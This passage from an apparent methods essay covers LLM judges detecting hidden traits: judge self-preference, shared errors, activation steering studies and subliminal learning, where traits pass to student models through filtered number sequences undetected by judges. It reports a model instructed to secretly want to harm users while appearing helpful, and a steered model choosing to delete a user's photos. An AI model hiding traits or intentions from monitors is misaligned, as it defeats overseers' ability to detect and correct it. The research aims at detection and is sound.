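Each judge does ten points better than the other on scenes written by its own family's model. Neither judge is better overall, and because both judge the same scenes, the gap can't come from one writer's scenes being easier. The human readers do about as well as the unrelated judge, which suggests that the related judge uses conventions that people don't share. If the readers had scored 90% and 86%, the better explanation would be that the unrelated judge was missing signs of anxiety that people can see.

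Wigler and colleagues compared judges on trait scores. Judges from other developers recovered the life-story scores almost as well as Anthropic's did, so related models do not always have a large advantage.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two judges can agree with each other on every text and still do no better than chance. Suppose 50 scenes are anxious and 50 are calm, and half of each group contain a stove. If both judges call a scene anxious whenever it contains a stove, they give the same answer on all 100 scenes, so their kappa with each other is 1. But each judge is right about only 25 of the anxious scenes and 25 of the calm ones. That is 50% agreement with the reference labels, the amount expected by chance, so each judge's kappa with the labels is 0.

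High kappa between judges can also mean that both are accurate. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) address this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure that adapts kappa to models' errors. The measure calculates expected agreement from how often each model is right, not from how often it uses each label:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

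For yes-or-no questions, if one model is right with probability a and the other with probability b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. The full measure also handles questions with more than two options and uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just the answer it chooses.

In this example, two judges each mislabel 10 of 100 texts. Fifty of the texts have the trait, and each judge labels 50 texts as having it.

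| Errors in common | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Goel and colleagues' similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, kappa is 0.64 only because both judges are usually right. Their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, so their similarity is 0. The similarity measure is therefore better than kappa for choosing judges whose mistakes differ.

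Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Awuni and colleagues note that this extends the concern beyond self-preference. Two models from different developers may make more similar mistakes than two from the same developer, so the developer's name is only a rough guide to how similar their errors are. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

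The measure requires correct answers to identify errors. In a study of hidden traits, the reference labels would have to serve as those answers. If a label is wrong, two judges that both read the text correctly will appear to share a mistake.

Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

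0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they make identical errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge. If they all give the same verdict on a random half of the texts and make independent errors on the rest, the vote is right 84.8% of the time.

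### Judges from other developers

A judge from a different developer is the simplest precaution against self-preference and family preference. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered models towards personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results. They checked this judge against models from different organisations and against human experts. Agreement among judges from different developers makes it less likely that the result reflects one developer's style or training methods.

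The judge can also be related to a model that helped create the test. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o turned personality questionnaire items into everyday scenarios, the steered model responded to them, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses. OpenAI makes both GPT models. If both associate being outgoing with the same narrow set of behaviours, GPT-4o may write scenarios that invite exactly those behaviours. Researchers should therefore check which models wrote the questions, scoring instructions and trait definitions, as well as the text.

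Two judges with different names may not provide an independent check. One steering study compared GPT-4o with GPT-oss-20B, but OpenAI makes both. Such a comparison can show whether a smaller judge gives similar results to a larger one, but not whether both favor text from their own model family.

The mix of judges also affects a panel's verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges, each from a different model family, to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. A balanced panel prevents one family's preference from dominating, but it can't remove an association that all the judges share.

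### Paraphrasing the texts

A researcher can also have an unrelated model paraphrase every text before the judge reads it. This could remove familiar phrases and rhythms that might make the judge favor the writer's style. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the content. "She climbed back up to look at the stove" might become "She returned upstairs to check the stove", and the association between stoves and anxiety would still affect the judge.

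Paraphrasing can also change the trait. "Check" sounds slightly more worried than "look at", and a model that tends to write smooth prose might remove the abrupt sentences that made a narrator seem tense. The paraphrasing model also adds its own style, so it should come from a different model family than the judge.

The researcher should paraphrase the texts from every condition and compare the judge's labels before and after. If the labels change, she can't tell from this alone whether the paraphrase removed a bias or damaged the evidence for the trait. She could then ask human readers to label a sample of both versions. If their labels stay the same, style is the more likely cause of the change in the judge's labels.

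### Human labels for every writer

Human labels for a sample from each condition can reveal all three problems, as long as the sample includes text from every writer. A sample from only one writer can't show whether the judge treats that writer differently from others.

The sample may need to be large, because a small one can detect gross favouritism but not a bias of a few points. If a judge mislabels about 20% of texts, then with 100 human-labelled texts from a related writer and 100 from an unrelated one, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. With 400 from each, the margin is about ±5.5 points.

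Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores. This works if the new texts resemble the ones used to estimate the bias. Their results varied between qualities and tasks, so a researcher can't assume that a correction estimated for helpfulness would work for anxiety.

### Whether more context makes a judge more valid

Researchers can also try to improve a judge by giving it more context, but higher agreement between judges afterwards doesn't always mean better judgments. Suppose two judges rate how conscientious diary writers are, and a researcher adds each writer's job to the prompt. If both judges assume that accountants are careful and musicians aren't, they will agree more often. Their ratings will be more valid only if those assumptions hold for these writers. The researcher can check this by comparing the ratings with the writers' questionnaire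 scores.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues measured how well a panel of three judges agreed with people. When each judge was given four similar responses that people had already labelled, two acceptable and two unacceptable, the panel's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.50 to 0.55. This was about the same as the 0.52 between two parents who rated the same responses. Agreement with human labels is better evidence of validity than agreement among the judges, because the judges didn't produce those labels.

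The improvement is small, however, and the examples may not explain all of it. The researchers chose each judge's weight and the cut-off separately for each version of the panel, picking the values that made the panel agree best with people's labels. They measured the 0.50 and 0.55 on those same labels, so both may be somewhat too high. A fairer test would fix the weights and the cut-off first, then compare the panel with and without examples on newly labelled responses.

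## Hidden traits that do not show in the text

Even an unrelated judge with good examples has only the text to work from, and the text may show little of what went on in the person or model that produced it. For example, a woman's lasting fear of flying is a trait, and the fear she feels during take-off is a state, but she can write a cheerful postcard from her seat that expresses neither. A novelist can also write about a terrified passenger while feeling calm.

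A language model can have a trait or be in a state that a reader cannot find in its text. It has a trait if it reliably behaves in a certain way, such as naming owls whenever someone asks for its favourite animal. A researcher can induce a state in it by steering it while it writes one answer. A blind judge tests only whether a reader can find the trait or state in the text.

### A pain direction added to the activations

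Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, measured a state and its expression separately. In earlier work, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other experiences. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of open Llama and Qwen models while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. Other runs used directions for sadness and fear, random directions, or no direction. "Injected pain" here means that the pain direction was added, which doesn't establish that the model felt anything.

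To see what trace the direction left, Ferrara trained probes like Keeman's on the models' activations. Ferrara scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. If 90 of 100 cases are sadness and 10 are pain, a classifier that always answers "sadness" has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

When the direction was present in the activations for the task and the answer, the probes separated pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. Ferrara then had the models process the same transcripts, including the altered answers, without any added direction. Probes trained on those activations reached only 58% to 77%, so they could not recover most of the difference between the two states from the words alone.

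The lower figure, 77%, comes from a trained classifier, not a prompted judge. It learned from labelled examples but used activations from only one point in the transcript, so its accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a reader could achieve. The near-perfect figure is less surprising than it sounds, because Ferrara had introduced the difference. As with Barenholtz's pain sentences, successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the information.

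### The same answers under two questions

Ferrara also gave an unsteered model the answers produced at the highest strength of pain steering, presented them as another person's writing, and asked it to choose their emotional tone from a list. It chose pain in 15% to 79% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompt presented the answers as the model's own and asked about its own state, it named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. A researcher who had asked only the second question might have concluded that the answers contained no sign of pain.

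High rates can mislead too. When Ferrara kept the direction active at this strength during the question, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself and in 38% of its judgments of neutral passages that the prompt attributed to someone else. Without the comparison to neutral passages, the reports would have looked like successful introspection.

The state also affected choices. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that would delete the user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. It chose deletion in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under the sadness direction and none without steering. Yet in a related button task, it never named pain when asked what had changed. A judge looking for pain in those reports would have missed a large change in behaviour.

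### When a keyword only appears in a list

Ferrara's keyword count shows that a word search can both miss real effects and find false ones. Llama completed ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" with each direction applied at several strengths. None of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain, such as "hurt" and "ache", so a search for them would have found no effect.

Words of negative self-evaluation, such as "guilty" and "worthless", did appear under the pain direction. The search found them in nine of ten completions at a medium strength, all ten at a higher one, and none without steering. But in 11 of these 19 completions, the match came from a list the model wrote, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy". Guilt is only a possible answer there and isn't attributed to anyone. Without those completions, four of ten remain at each strength, so the increase between the two disappears.

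The full count is still evidence that the direction changed Llama's vocabulary, since a fear direction and a random one produced at most one match in ten. But more than half of the matches in that count are false positives for the claim that Llama described itself as guilty or worthless.

### Traits transmitted through numbers

Some of Ferrara's altered answers looked painful to a reader. In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025, the text may contain nothing that a reader would connect with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

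1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and think about it all the time.
2. The teacher continued thousands of random number sequences.
3. They discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared it with a second student, trained on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction.

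The effect can be large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats named cats 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example answer from such a student.

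Trait transfer from teacher to student models is also uneven. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored elephants, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

The teacher and student also need to start from the same weights. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have reliably shown the effect only between such models. When Blank and colleagues gave the cat-loving Qwen teacher's numbers to Qwen models of other sizes, those models' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

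### Attempts to find the trait in the data

Looking at the numbers doesn't reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that a teacher model instructed to love pandas overused numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, but so did the same model without the instruction. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of sequences apart had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

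Prompted models have also failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues tried both an external model as a judge and in-context learning, which means putting the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. Neither identified the trait.

Blank and colleagues made the judge's task easier by telling it what to look for. Before training their students, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 flag any sequence with a possible link to cats. The prompt listed examples such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, 24 for its whiskers and 99 97 116, the ASCII codes for "cat". The student still acquired the preference for cats from the sequences that passed, so the judge hadn't removed whatever transmitted it.

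The data may still contain a detectable signal despite these failures. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Amram measured the probability the model assigned to a sequence when given a description of an owl-loving assistant, and again when given a description of a train-loving assistant. The sequence's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, and Amram added the scores when there were several sequences.

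The AUC for telling the owl-lover's numbers from the train-lover's was 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with thirty. Prompted judges, given the same sequences and both possible instructions, reached only 0.68 (GPT-4.1) and 0.61 (Olmo, which had generated the numbers) with thirty.

If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, a simple rule describes this growth:

z(AUC for k texts) = √k × z(AUC for one text)

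For 0.62 and thirty texts, it predicts 0.95, close to what Amram found. For an AUC of 0.53, like that of van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier, it predicts 0.66 with thirty texts and 0.99 with a thousand, if the 0.53 reflects a real difference rather than noise. A result near chance on single texts is therefore weak evidence that a large collection contains no signal.

More texts don't help a judge that misinterprets the signal. Amram had two prompted judges separate the owl-lover's numbers from those of a model with no special instruction. With thirty sequences, their AUCs were 0.02 and 0.21. An AUC of 0.02 means the judge separated the two sources almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Amram points out that only labelled examples would justify reversing the judge's answers.

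The base-model method also outperformed the prompted judges on ordinary prose. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest, then filtered out any answers that gave this away. Given thirty answers, the base-model method distinguished this model from one with no special instruction with an AUC of 0.94, while the prompted judges scored 0.48 and 0.36. The method may partly be detecting that the model had received some instruction. A description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention also separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones perfectly, although the owl-lover had no hidden intention. But the method could also distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship, with an AUC of 0.88.

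### An explanation in terms of steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, shifting the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats when the subject allows it, and it has side effects specific to that model, such as making some digits slightly more likely. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same weights can imitate those digits by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, the shift would have different side effects, so a student with those weights doesn't acquire the preference from the numbers.

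The main evidence comes from adding and removing the vector. Removing it from the teacher while keeping the instruction meant that the numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Adding it to a model without the instruction made the numbers transmit the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

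Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this. They found the expected shift in students whose teachers they had steered, but not in students whose teachers had received an instruction. The two studies used mostly different models and measured activations at different points in the text, which may explain the disagreement.

Both studies look for the trait inside the model, where it can be easier to find than in the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recovered animal preferences without knowing what to look for. They trained copies of one model on several kinds of data from the same teacher and looked for a change in the weights that was consistent across the copies. When they amplified this change, the model began to mention the animal in answers on other topics. The method always returns some direction of change, so a researcher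 still has to check that it represents a trait.

### A judge that knows the trait

Blank and colleagues also used a judge for a different purpose, to check whether a student had acquired a persona such as a pirate. They gave the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, a reply from the original model and one from the trained student. In the prompt, they named the trait, listed keywords such as "matey" and "treasure", and asked whether the student's reply had shifted towards that trait.

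This judge is not blind, because its prompt names the trait and identifies which reply came from the trained model. It also counts keywords as evidence instead of excluding them. This is reasonable for confirming an obvious change, such as a student that introduces itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack", but success there doesn't suggest that the judge could detect the pirate trait in the teacher's numbers. Researchers could test how much the prompt influences the judge's answers by sometimes giving it two replies from the original model.

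### What a negative result supports

If a judge finds no trait, the result shows only that this judge, given this question, didn't detect the trait in these texts. The writer may lack the trait, have it without expressing it, or express it in a way the judge can't recognise. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs to know whether the judge would have detected the trait if it had been there.

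She therefore needs known positives, texts in which she has good reason to believe the trait is present. Ferrara included a similar control for self-reports. After training on examples, the models named the injected state correctly in every test on new tasks, so the question and answer format allowed correct reports. But the control worked only for the states in the training examples. When tested on other states, the trained Qwen model named between 0% and 6% of them correctly, and it reported sadness as pain every time.

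A judge that recognises cats in stories about cats may not recognise them in numbers, so the known positives used to test it should be about as subtle as the suspected trait. One way to produce them is to steer a model at decreasing strengths and see where the judge stops detecting the trait.

How much a zero is worth depends on the judge's sensitivity to these known positives. If a judge marks none of n texts, the share it would mark in the long run is, with 95% confidence, no higher than

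1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 120 texts, this is 2.5%, the limit Ferrara reports for 120 trials without a detection. But this only limits how often the judge gives the label. To limit how often the trait is present, she must also correct for the judge's errors. If the judge never makes false positives, she only needs to divide by its sensitivity. The table shows the largest share of texts that could have the trait when the judge has marked none.

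| Judge's sensitivity | 30 texts | 120 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 48% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 2% | No limit | No limit | 15% |

A judge with a sensitivity of 2% could mark none of 120 texts even if all of them had the trait. The table assumes that the texts are independent and the sensitivity is known exactly, so real limits are looser. If a judge marks texts with and without the trait equally often, its verdicts give no information about the trait, however many texts it judges.

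Subliminal learning can provide known positives without relying on a reader. If a student acquires the trait from a set of numbers and a control student doesn't, the numbers must have carried something that transmits it, regardless of a judge's verdict. But numbers that don't transmit the trait may still carry signs of it. Amram's students named owls at most 2% of the time after training on the owl-lover's numbers, although the base model could tell those numbers from the train-lover's.
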